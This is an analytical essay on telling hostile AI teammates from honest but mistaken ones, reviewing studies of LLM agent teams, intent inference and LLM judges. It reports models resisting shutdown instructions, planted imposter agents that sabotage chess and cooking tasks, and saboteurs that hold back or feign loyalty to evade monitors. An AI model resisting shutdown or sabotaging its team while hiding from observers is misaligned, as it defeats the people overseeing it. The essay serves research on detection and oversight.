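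| Misplaced parts out of ten that lead to an accusation | Helpers accused | Saboteurs missed, if they misplace 88% | Saboteurs missed, if they misplace 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | almost 0% | 15% |
| 3 | 11% | almost 0% | 38% |
| 4 | 2.3% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 85% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95% |

A cut-off of five or six makes both mistakes rare against open saboteurs, but no cut-off works well against saboteurs that hold back. If 1% of teammates are saboteurs and all of them hold back, the best cut-off is six when the two mistakes are equally bad, four when missing a saboteur is ten times as bad as accusing a helper, and two when it is a hundred times as bad. With a cut-off of two, the observer accuses a third of helpers and still misses 15% of saboteurs.

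An observer can also postpone the verdict. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use two thresholds, with a zone between them in which there isn't enough evidence either way. They compare how likely an agent's policy makes an outcome with the most and least likely that any policy could make it:

(P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

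In their case study, a score of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intent and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. They also require the agent's influence on the outcome, P_max − P_min, to average at least 0.5, because an agent that could hardly have changed what happened reveals little about what it wanted.

In the case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks its view. The car scored 0.73, but its influence was only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. The method then generated more scenes, varying how slippery the road was, how careful the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. After 21 scenes, the average influence reached 0.5 and the score was 0.84, enough to count as evidence of intent. In a comparison of three driving programs, the final scores were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14, and the result for the program that scored 0.53 was still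 inconclusive after 100 scenes.

At the bins, the teammate decides where each part goes, so its influence is 1 and its score is the share of parts it misplaces. The saboteur that misplaces 30% gets no verdict, which is better than clearing it. But the helper with swapped bins scores 0.88, and the method treats this as evidence of intent. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the agent's beliefs, so they claim only incomplete evidence. Their method also requires a correct model of the environment and access to the agent's policy, which an observer at the bins doesn't have.

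### One behaviour, two objectives

Even an agent's complete policy may not be enough to tell whether it is a saboteur. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) describe a robot chef in a kitchen one corridor wide. It cooks well, but if a partner comes too close, it stops for the rest of the session and blocks the corridor, so nobody can finish a dish. The robot may have learned to do this because its designers rewarded safety, or because they rewarded it for making a particular partner fail. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so Wang and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the objective.

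ROTATE trains an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates by generating new teammates that the agent handles badly. An obvious way to do this is to reward a teammate for the gap between the score its ideal partner would get with it and the score the agent gets. But a teammate can widen this gap by cooperating in situations that the ideal partner reaches and ruining the game in situations that only the agent reaches. ROTATE's definition of sabotage comes from this problem. An objective encourages sabotage if a teammate can gain by becoming so incompetent in the situations only the agent reaches that *no* partner could do well from there.

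A low score with one partner doesn't by itself show sabotage, because the teammate may be following a convention that the partner doesn't know. ROTATE discourages sabotage by also rewarding the teammate for how well its best partner could do from every situation it encounters in training.

Wang and colleagues tested this in a game of up to five rounds. The two players earn a point if they both choose H or both choose T. Either can also choose "sabotage", which costs a point and ends the game. A teammate trained only to widen the gap was almost certain to choose sabotage after more than a third of the 341 possible histories that leave the game still running, while the one trained by ROTATE almost never chose it. The researchers could compare the two objectives because they had written them. An observer who doesn't know the objective has to find a situation in which a loyal teammate and a saboteur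 would act differently.

### Telling the teammate the truth

In the bin example, the simplest such situation is when somebody tells the teammate which bin the collector empties. Suppose the teammate has misplaced ten parts in a row, so the probability of sabotage is at the 17% ceiling. A helper that had the bins mixed up and believes the correction will now use the right bin 88% of the time, while a saboteur that ignores it will keep using the wrong one. If the next part goes in the right bin, the probability of sabotage falls to 3%. If it goes in the wrong bin, the probability rises to 60%, and a second wrong bin raises it to 92%.

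The observer also has to consider that a helper may not hear the correction or may not believe it. If this is true of 10% of helpers with swapped bins, the probability of sabotage can't rise above 67%, however many more parts the teammate misplaces.

A patient saboteur will pretend that the correction helped. If the observer assumes that half of all saboteurs would do this, the observer's probability of sabotage can't fall below 9%, however well the teammate sorts from then on. But pretending also delays the sabotage, since the team gets its parts for as long as the saboteur keeps it up.

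Researchers have done something similar with language models that interfere with a mechanism that would shut them down during a task. The models might do this out of self-preservation or because they misunderstand which instruction matters more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team analysed the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it saw as its main goal. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

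Other models were harder to correct. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* tested increasingly clear instructions, the strongest of which gave the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not always end it. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that the behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. A model that stops when told clearly probably misunderstood before, but continuing doesn't prove hostility, since a model may still give the instruction too little weight.

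### Errors that follow what the teammate can see

A saboteur needs information to do worse than chance. Suppose the collector now picks a bin at random for each part, and a lamp shows which one. The teammate can see the lamp only half the time, but the observer always can.

| Share of parts misplaced | Lamp visible to the teammate | Lamp hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | 12% | 50% |
| Saboteur | 88% | 50% |
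| Saboteur that acts loyal when it can see | 12% | 50% |

A helper does better when it can see the lamp that shows the collector's choice, while an open saboteur does worse. The patient saboteur looks exactly like a helper but does no more harm than one. If it learned the collector's choice some other way, it could misplace more than half of the parts while the lamp was hidden, but ignorance can't explain doing worse than chance. Someone has to explain the lamp first, because a helper that thinks it marks the bin *not* to use would look like an open saboteur.

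Fakers in forced-choice tests can make the open saboteur's mistake. Orthey and colleagues describe an earlier study that used 100 puzzles of increasing difficulty. Honest examinees got worse as the puzzles got harder. The fakers did worse than chance on the easy puzzles and moved towards chance on the hard ones, so they lowered their scores most where the right answer was clearest.

In the second version of their test, Orthey and colleagues varied how see-through the coloured squares were. This shouldn't affect which square a person who can't tell red from green chooses, but a faker may think it should. They found a significant link between faintness and right answers in 28% of the students who had been trying to answer at random, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. Among those 28%, some gave more right answers when the colours were strong, and others gave fewer. The test caught only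 a minority of the students, and the comparison group was a random-number generator rather than colour-blind people.

Examinees who know how a test works can avoid its traps. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* points out that an examinee who notices that a supposedly difficult task is easy may perform normally. It also cites a finding that 48% of US lawyers think they should tell their clients about psychological tests.

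### Errors that grow with the stakes

A helper that makes only random errors makes fewer mistakes with valuable parts. At β = 2, it misplaces a part that it knows is worth 3 points about once in 400 attempts. A saboteur or a helper that has the bins mixed up will almost always misplace it. Raising the stakes can quickly rule out clumsiness but can't distinguish a saboteur from a mistaken helper.

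A saboteur can exploit an observer that only adds up the evidence. Suppose every tenth part is worth 3 points and the others 1 point each. The saboteur sorts the nine ordinary parts correctly and misplaces the valuable one. For every ten parts, the team loses a quarter of the value, but the observer's log-odds of sabotage fall by 2 × (9 − 3) = 12.

An observer can compare a teammate's error rates for ordinary and valuable parts. If the teammate misplaces only the valuable ones, neither random errors nor swapped bins can explain it. A loyal helper might still do this if it received the wrong instructions for valuable parts or gets nervous when handling them. The observer can test for nerves by quietly including valuable parts that look ordinary and ordinary parts labeled as valuable. A nervous helper and a saboteur will both respond to the label, but a helper with the wrong instructions will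 change bins once someone corrects it.

The patient saboteur can respond by misplacing ordinary and valuable parts at the same rate. It then looks clumsy again, but it can no longer concentrate its harm on the parts that matter most. If it misplaces only 12% of parts, it is indistinguishable from a helper and does the team no more harm on ordinary parts than a helper does.

### Rating goodwill and skill separately

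The usual observer puts a teammate on a single scale from loyal to hostile, so a failure of skill makes the teammate seem more hostile. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents separate scales for warmth and competence. After each interaction, an agent rates its partner from 1 to 7 on four warmth traits, such as trustworthiness and maliciousness, and four competence traits, such as ability and reliability. It cites evidence for each rating and uses the ratings in its next decision. The instructions define ability purely as success in carrying out intended actions, so that an uncooperative partner doesn't automatically seem incompetent.

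The researchers tested this in two repeated games: the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by exploiting the other, and the stag hunt, where both do best if both cooperate. The agent, the small model Qwen3-8B, played 50 rounds against a scripted opponent. Two probabilities controlled the opponent's behavior: how likely it was to choose cooperation and how likely it was to carry out its choice. Each was 0 or 1 in the clear version and 0.15 or 0.85 in the noisy version. A baseline agent saw the same history and reasoned about it without rating traits.

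The table gives F1 scores for how well the agents judged their opponents. Both false alarms and misses lower the score, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Game and trait | Baseline, all opponents | With ratings, all opponents | Baseline, noisy opponents | With ratings, noisy opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, competence | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
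| Stag hunt, competence | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Stag hunt, cooperation | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

The ratings helped most with judging whether the opponent wanted to cooperate, and they led to better play. The agent's shortfall from the best possible payoff fell from 65% to 15% in the stag hunt and from 135% to 78% in the prisoner's dilemma.

Separating intent from ability is easier in the games than at the bins. In the games, the agent can infer the opponent's intent from the action it chose and its ability from whether the action succeeded. At the bins, an observer would need to see which bin the teammate aimed for as well as where the part landed. This would reveal a helper's slips, but a helper that has the bins mixed up would aim for the wrong one and get a low warmth rating. A saboteur that aimed for the right bin and pretended to fumble would look warm and incompetent.

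Abdurahman and colleagues also used the method in Werewolf, a game in which a few of nine players secretly work against the rest. On a seven-point scale, villagers were rated on average about 0.75 points higher than werewolves for trustworthiness and 0.73 points lower for maliciousness. These averages don't show how often a villager who plays badly is rated like a werewolf. Agents were more likely to vote out players with high maliciousness ratings. With Qwen3-8B, the average task score rose from 43 to 56. GPT-4o-mini tended to give everyone similar, positive ratings, and its score rose only from 25 to 30, which was not statistically significant. Its score reached 36 when it used ratings written by Qwen3-8B. Abdurahman and colleagues warn that the method may be slow to notice a partner that suddenly changes, because it looks for stable patterns. That would help a saboteur that first earns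 trust.

Another way to separate the two is to estimate both from a group's behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everyone shares a true reward function but that each person acts on a distorted version of it, with their own β. The method estimates the shared reward together with each person's distortion and β. In a small grid with five simulated people, the policy it learned did 30% better on average than one from a standard method that treated all five as one expert.

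At the bins, where a correctly sorted part is worth 1, both a saboteur and a helper with swapped bins would have a distortion of −2. The method could identify who deviates from the group but not why. Even the shared reward is uncertain, because a shared reward of zero with a separate distortion for each person explains the behaviour equally well. Beliaev and Pedarsani make this explanation less likely by penalising large distortions, but they don't guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

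### Learning how each goal looks in practice

An observer can learn from recordings of agents instead of modelling their skill. In GRAIL, Elhadad and colleagues train one policy per goal to imitate the recorded agents. They compare a new agent's first few actions with what each policy would have done, and choose the goal whose policy comes closest. For the imitation, they tried behaviour cloning and two methods that train a policy until a second program can't tell its behaviour from the recordings. One of those two also infers a reward function.

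When agents had fixed route preferences, all three versions achieved a perfect F1 score, while the standard method, which assumes near-optimal behaviour, achieved between 0.3 and 0.5. For other kinds of behaviour, the results depended on the number of goals and how much of the path the observer saw.

| Behaviour | Goals | Path visible | Standard method | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial imitation | Adversarial imitation with a reward |
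|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted moves | 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Wasted moves | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Shortest path | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Assuming that agents are rational works slightly better than learning how they behave if they take the shortest path and there are few goals, but learning works better when the assumption is wrong. All the agents were simulated, and those pursuing the same goal shared the same quirks, so a single policy per goal could capture their behavior.

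Teammates at the bins don't all share the same quirks. Suppose the observer learns a single policy from a group of helpers, 5% of whom have the bins swapped. The learned policy misplaces 16% of parts, which is the group's average. If the observer uses this policy as the likelihood for each part, it still puts the probability of sabotage at 91% after four wrong bins in a row, although the correct figure is 17%. With this policy, as with the Boltzmann model, the observer treats each wrong bin as an independent accident. It would have to learn a separate policy for helpers with swapped bins, and that policy would look the same as the saboteurs'.

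GRAIL also chooses from a fixed list of goals, so it assigns a listed goal even to a teammate that is pursuing some other goal. At the bins, the recordings of sabotage would have to come from saboteurs the team has already caught, who are unlikely to include the patient ones.

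## False accusations measured in teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents can work on a task as a team by exchanging messages. When one contributes something bad, the others have to judge whether it made a mistake or is working against them. They make this judgment without an explicit Boltzmann model and without being given a β or a prior over goals.

The connection between these false accusations and the observer at the bins is an analogy. A prompt warning that a teammate may be an imposter suggests two kinds of teammate, honest and hostile. The agent has to think of the third kind, honest but wrong, by itself. An observer that has never considered swapped bins is also missing an explanation, but unlike a language model, it can't add the missing one.

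### Four agents and a chessboard

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, had four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro play chess as a team against the engine Stockfish, set to about the strength of a national-level player. On each turn, Stockfish also picked four candidate moves for the team, ranging from the best to a very poor one. Each agent analysed one candidate without knowing its rating. All four then read one another's analyses, recommended a move and voted. The agents had no memory of earlier turns.

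After 20 moves by each side, Stockfish scored the position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Each version of the team played 20 games from the same 20 openings. In some versions, the prompts warned every agent that one of them might be an imposter, although none was. In others, a much weaker model from xAI took over one seat, with the seat chosen again each turn. That model was trying to help, but when it played alone, it lost badly even to a far weaker setting of Stockfish.

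| Team | Median final score | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent playing alone | 0 | −8 |
| Four agents, no warning | +198 | +271 |
| Four agents, one of them weak but honest | +91 | +87 |
| Warned team, no imposter | +46.5 | +159 |
| Warned team, one member weak but honest | +64 | +145 |

At the median, the team lost about a pawn and a half because of the warning, compared with a pawn because of an incompetent member.

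### Accusing the innocent

In the transcript of one game without an imposter, a warned agent called Clara noticed that her own analysis had been nonsense, because she had claimed that a knight covered a square it didn't cover and had suggested a move that lost the queen. "Since I generated that absurd reasoning, I must have been the imposter", she wrote, but added that she might only have malfunctioned. In another game, three honest agents who had been warned accused different teammates on the same turn. One of them based its accusation on an illegal pawn capture that a teammate had described.

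When the weak player was present, the strong agents had an obvious suspect. On one turn, all three agreed that the weak player was the imposter because it had put several pieces on the wrong squares. They were right about the squares, but the player was only bad at chess. Their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent judgments would have been, because the agents were copies of one model and had read the same warning. They were therefore likely to make the same mistake of inferring a hostile motive from a false claim.

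Le Mercier and colleagues think the agents assumed there was an imposter when there only might be one. Suppose an honest agent is sure that exactly one of its three teammates is an imposter, and one teammate then makes a mistake that is 7.39 times as likely from an imposter as from an honest agent, the same ratio as for a wrong bin. The agent should put the probability that this teammate is the imposter at 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or 79%. If it had started with only a 10% chance of any imposter, the figure would be 20%.

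The same confusion can lead an agent to accuse itself. In further games, a separate program estimated how likely each agent was to be an imposter, and each agent saw the estimates for its three teammates before voting. With no imposter present, nearly all the estimates were zero. Some of the warned agents concluded that, since everyone else was innocent, they must be the imposter. This argument appeared in about 60 of the roughly 470 summaries of warned agents' reasoning that discussed the estimates, but in only about one in 140 for agents that hadn't been warned.

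The argument is valid only if there must be an imposter. If there is a 10% chance of one, and each of the four agents is equally likely to be it, then once the other three are cleared, the probability that the last agent is the imposter is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.9), or 2.7%.

Some agents also inferred skill from goodwill, the reverse of the usual mistake. In the games without a warning, agents took a low probability of being an imposter as a sign that the teammate's chess was sound in 29% of the summaries that discussed the estimates. Agents that had recommended the best move against the majority gave it up in 22 of 26 cases when they saw the estimates, compared with 8 of 26 when they didn't. The accompanying text encouraged this with an instruction to prefer moves backed by trusted teammates, which amounts to following the majority when nobody is under suspicion. Explicit Trait Inference addresses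 the confusion of goodwill with skill by rating warmth and competence separately.

### How much the warning cost

The transcripts contain the accusations, but it is less certain that they lowered the score. The warned team chose the best move about as often as the unwarned team, 67% of the time versus 65%. It played the worst of the four candidate moves three times in 387 turns, compared with once in 314 for the unwarned team, so the final scores depend on a few bad moves. The clearest change was in the length of the agents' thinking before each vote, which grew from an average of 133 to 235 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

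Le Mercier and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the warned and unwarned teams. But their test combines four measures, including the amount of thinking, so it doesn't show that the warning lowered the score.

Another of their comparisons shows how much scores can vary by chance. When unwarned agents saw the estimates about their teammates, the team's median score fell from +198 to +93 centipawns and its mean from +271 to +4. Most of the extra loss per move came from a few very bad moves. In the two sets of games where agents saw estimates and there was no imposter, the team played such a move 17 times, and in 16 of those cases a majority had already recommended it before anyone saw the estimates. A gap of more than 100 centipawns, which the researchers treat as a difference that matters, can therefore arise largely from something other than the change being tested,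 and the 151.5-centipawn gap for the warning is only somewhat larger.

The table also gives little support to the idea that a scapegoat helps a suspicious team. Le Mercier and colleagues point out that the warned team did better with a weak member to blame, but the medians differ by only 17.5 centipawns, and the mean was worse with the weak member.

The warning seemed to help when there was a real imposter, an agent with secret instructions to argue for weak moves. Against the researchers' early imposters, the median was −116 without the warning and +72 with it. Against later, more harmful ones, it was −284.5 without and +145 with. These comparisons don't isolate the warning's effect either, because the imposters in the warned games followed somewhat different rules about which moves they had to push.

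Taken at face value, the mean scores show that the warning loses 111.5 centipawns when there is no imposter and gains 251 or 305 when there is one. Means, unlike medians, can be averaged across cases, so the warning improves the overall average only if more than 27–31% of games have an imposter. If 1% of agents were saboteurs, as at the bins, only about 4% of teams of four would include one, and it would be better not to warn them. The scores are uncertain, which makes this threshold uncertain too, but the error would have to be large to lower it to 4%.

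### A model as the judge

Another method is to let the agents play without a warning and have a model outside the team judge them. Le Mercier and colleagues first gave complete deliberations, without any examples, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model the agents ran on. It caught 52 of 132 imposters and missed 61%. In almost all the misses, the judge reasoned that the agent was honest because it argued in good faith for a reasonable move, whereas an imposter would push a bad one. The judge modeled saboteurs as doing as much harm as possible, so it cleared the ones that held back.

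The judge also accused 22 honest agents, so 30% of its accusations were false. In most of these cases, it treated an agent as deceptive for changing its mind between its first analysis and its recommendation. But the discussion is meant to change minds, and in the unwarned team, agents revised 23% of their initial top choices after reading the others. Of those revisions, 64% led to a better move. An observer that assumes fixed beliefs has a similar problem with a teammate that is still learning.

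In a second test, the researchers asked the model about one agent at a time and gave it a few labelled examples. The test covered 240 imposters and 720 honest agents.

| Labelled examples in the prompt | Imposters caught | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 6.4% |

Le Mercier and colleagues report in their summary that prompting with examples flags 6–13% of honest agents, a slightly wider range than in these detailed results. Even without examples, the model missed 13% of imposters, compared with 61% in the first test. The tests differed in format and sample, so the 61% miss rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

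Even with a false-flag rate of 6.4%, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common imposters are. In the test, one agent in four was an imposter, and 84% of flags were correct. If only 1% of agents were imposters, a flag from the judge with ten examples would raise the probability that an agent is an imposter from 1% to 14%. A flag from the judge without examples would raise it to 7%, about as much as one wrong bin would.

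False accusations also add up when the judge evaluates agents every turn. If the errors are independent, an honest agent with a 6.4% chance of being flagged each turn has a 73% chance of being flagged at least once over 20 turns. With three honest agents on the team, the chance that at least one is flagged is 98%. If the errors have a shared cause, such as one agent's habit of changing its mind, the judge will flag fewer agents, but it will flag the same ones repeatedly.

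By contrast, a small model that the researchers had trained on labelled deliberations missed more sabotage but made fewer false accusations. It flagged an honest agent only once in 3,184 judgements during games without an imposter, and it flagged the more harmful imposters on only about a third of their turns. At those rates, an imposter that stays for seven turns has a 94% chance of being flagged at least once, whereas an honest agent's chance over 20 turns is below 1%. A cautious judge that can make many judgements can therefore miss most individual acts of sabotage and still be likely to flag the imposter.

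### Looking for a culprit in the kitchen

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), the agents have to talk while they work, whereas the chess game stops for discussion. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini play a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each has its own job, and together they serve as many onion and tomato soups as they can in three minutes. The experiment had 720 games, 30 for each combination of three kitchens, two prompts and four kinds of team.

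One kind of team was fully cooperative. In the others, Player 2 followed hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time in one of three ways:

- the *reneger* agrees to do a task and then does a different one;
- the *misallocator* does its own job but keeps taking over other players' jobs as well;
- the *disruptor* puts ingredients down on out-of-the-way tables, so that someone has to fetch them.

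During a slowdown, the weaker of the two prompts told the other players to point out the bottleneck and ask the player responsible for that job to fix it. The stronger one told them to name the player who had caused the problem, describe the problem and give one corrective instruction.

In teams with no misaligned member, the stronger prompt cut the average by 37.5%, from 8.0 soups to 5.0. Heo and colleagues conclude from the chat logs that agents mistook the ordinary delays of a shared kitchen for a teammate's failure. Each correction then interrupted both the player who wrote it and the player who had to respond. Under the weaker prompt, the same delays would often have resolved without any messages.

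The stronger prompt seemed to help against two of the three misaligned members, but Heo and colleagues give two sets of figures for the weaker prompt. The table shows the average number of soups from their comparison of the two prompts, followed by the averages they give elsewhere for the weaker prompt across all three kitchens.

| Player 2 | Weaker prompt | Stronger prompt | Weaker prompt, figures given elsewhere |
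|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Relative to the last column, the gains for the misallocator and the disruptor almost disappear, while cooperative teams still lose 32%. The evidence that looking for a culprit does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps.

The kitchen study measures something slightly different from false attributions of hostility, because its stronger prompt asks who is responsible but not whether that player meant harm. Heo and colleagues also analysed the chat in detail only for games with a misaligned member. Under the weaker prompt, teams directed a correction at Player 2 in 88–97% of those games, but there is no matching figure for games where Player 2 was innocent. An innocent Player 2 would also get some complaints about missing tomatoes,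 since its job is to bring them.

Naming the culprit often didn't help much, either. Teams directed corrections at the disruptor in 97% of games, but only 31% of games had a message that both addressed it and described what was wrong. More often, teams repeated an order, such as to bring the tomato slice now, without adding information. Even the better messages mentioned the missing ingredient, not the misplaced item that had caused the shortage several steps earlier. Teams recovered most clearly from the reneger, whose broken promises anyone could check against the board.

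A delayed symptom can also lead a team to blame the wrong player. In a small pilot with five games per kitchen, Heo and colleagues gave the disruptor's instructions to players at different stages of the work. The team took 72–77 steps to name the disruptor if it was one of the two players who fetched ingredients, but 118–138 if it worked at a later stage. They suggest that in the slower cases the team first blamed the two who fetched ingredients.

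### An earlier defence against faulty agents

The practice of warning agents about one another predates the chess and kitchen studies. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, first released in 2024, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, models several generations behind those in the other two studies. They made one agent in a team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would introduce hard-to-notice errors or by corrupting its messages directly. They refer to "clumsy or even malicious agents" and look for one defence against both.

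One defence, the Challenger, changes every agent's instructions so that agents can question each other's work. According to Le Mercier and colleagues, the new instructions warn each agent that a vicious agent is taking part and ask it to judge whether each message comes from that agent. A second defence, the Inspector, adds an agent that reads all messages and corrects any errors it finds, which it can do without deciding who is hostile.

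The researchers tested both on a team of three agents that writes computer programs. The table shows the percentage of programming problems it solved.

| Team | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| One agent with faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| One agent with corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

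The Challenger recovered most of the loss and lowered a healthy team's score by only 1.6 points, about three problems out of 164. That is a much smaller loss than the warning seemed to cause at chess or the stronger prompt caused in the kitchen. Unfounded suspicion may do little harm in programming because it usually just leads somebody to check the code again. Huang and colleagues even found that planted errors sometimes improved a team's work. In one example, an agent noticed an error the researchers had inserted and asked for a correction, and the corrected program also fixed an older mistake that nobody had mentioned.

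Their study measured only the quality of the final work, so it doesn't show how often the agents suspected an innocent teammate. It does include an example of misplaced trust, in which an agent spotted a bug, got back the same faulty code with a comment claiming the bug had been fixed, and then approved the code.

### When blaming a weak member is reasonable

The three strong chess players who called the weak one an imposter were wrong about its motives, but they had good reason to ignore its analysis. An agent that gets the bishop's square wrong gives unreliable analysis, whatever its motives. If the team only has to choose a move, a false accusation that leads it to discard bad advice may be harmless.

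However, the agents could discard bad advice without accusing anyone. The team with a weak member scored a median of +91 centipawns without the warning and +64 with it, so calling the player hostile brought no visible gain over judging its chess unconvincing. The warned team had the higher mean, +145 to +87, but both differences are below the researchers' threshold of 100 centipawns.

Mistaking incompetence for hostility can also make an agent use advice wrongly. Suppose each of four candidate moves is equally likely to be the best, and a weak but honest player recommends the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. Its recommendation raises a move's chance of being the best from 25% to 40%. A listener who thinks the player is an imposter that never recommends the best move would instead rule that move out, and would do worse than if it had ignored the advice.

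The chess accusations also had no lasting effect, because the agents forgot them after each turn. If the agents had remembered them, they would have held the weak model's mistakes against the wrong agent, since the weak model took a different seat each turn. An accusation does more harm when it leads the team to exclude a member or stop sharing information with it. An easier task or a second check of its work might be enough for a weak member, but neither would make it safe to keep a saboteur.

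The misallocator in the kitchen is a harder case because it has hidden instructions both to intrude on other players' jobs and to keep ingredients moving towards the right place. In one kitchen, its extra work did little harm. A teammate could rightly criticise it for getting in the way, but would be wrong to accuse it of trying to ruin the soup, even though Heo and colleagues had planted it as a misaligned member.

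### Planted enemies and missing helpers

In the chess and kitchen studies, the hostile agents followed written instructions. An agent that turned against its team for its own reasons might behave less consistently or hide better. But because the researchers planted the hostile agents, they know which agents are innocent and can recognise false accusations.

Each result on warnings also comes from one model and one task. Le Mercier and colleagues tried eight model configurations, found only two that played chess competently, and compared warnings only on the better one. They don't claim their numbers would hold elsewhere. Heo and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with models from Google and Alibaba and found the same ranking of the three misaligned members, but they tested the stronger prompt only on GPT-5.4 mini, with 30 pairs of games per comparison.

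The biggest gap in the three experiments is that none included a competent, loyal agent with one piece of false information, such as an outdated instruction or a wrong map. Like the helper with swapped bins, that agent would make the same mistake every time and defend it with sound arguments. The only unreliable but honest member in the chess games was a model that made many different mistakes, some of them absurd, such as getting a bishop's position wrong. It is closest to the helper with a high rate of random error. A suspicious team would have much more trouble telling the misinformed agent from an imposter than it had with this model.
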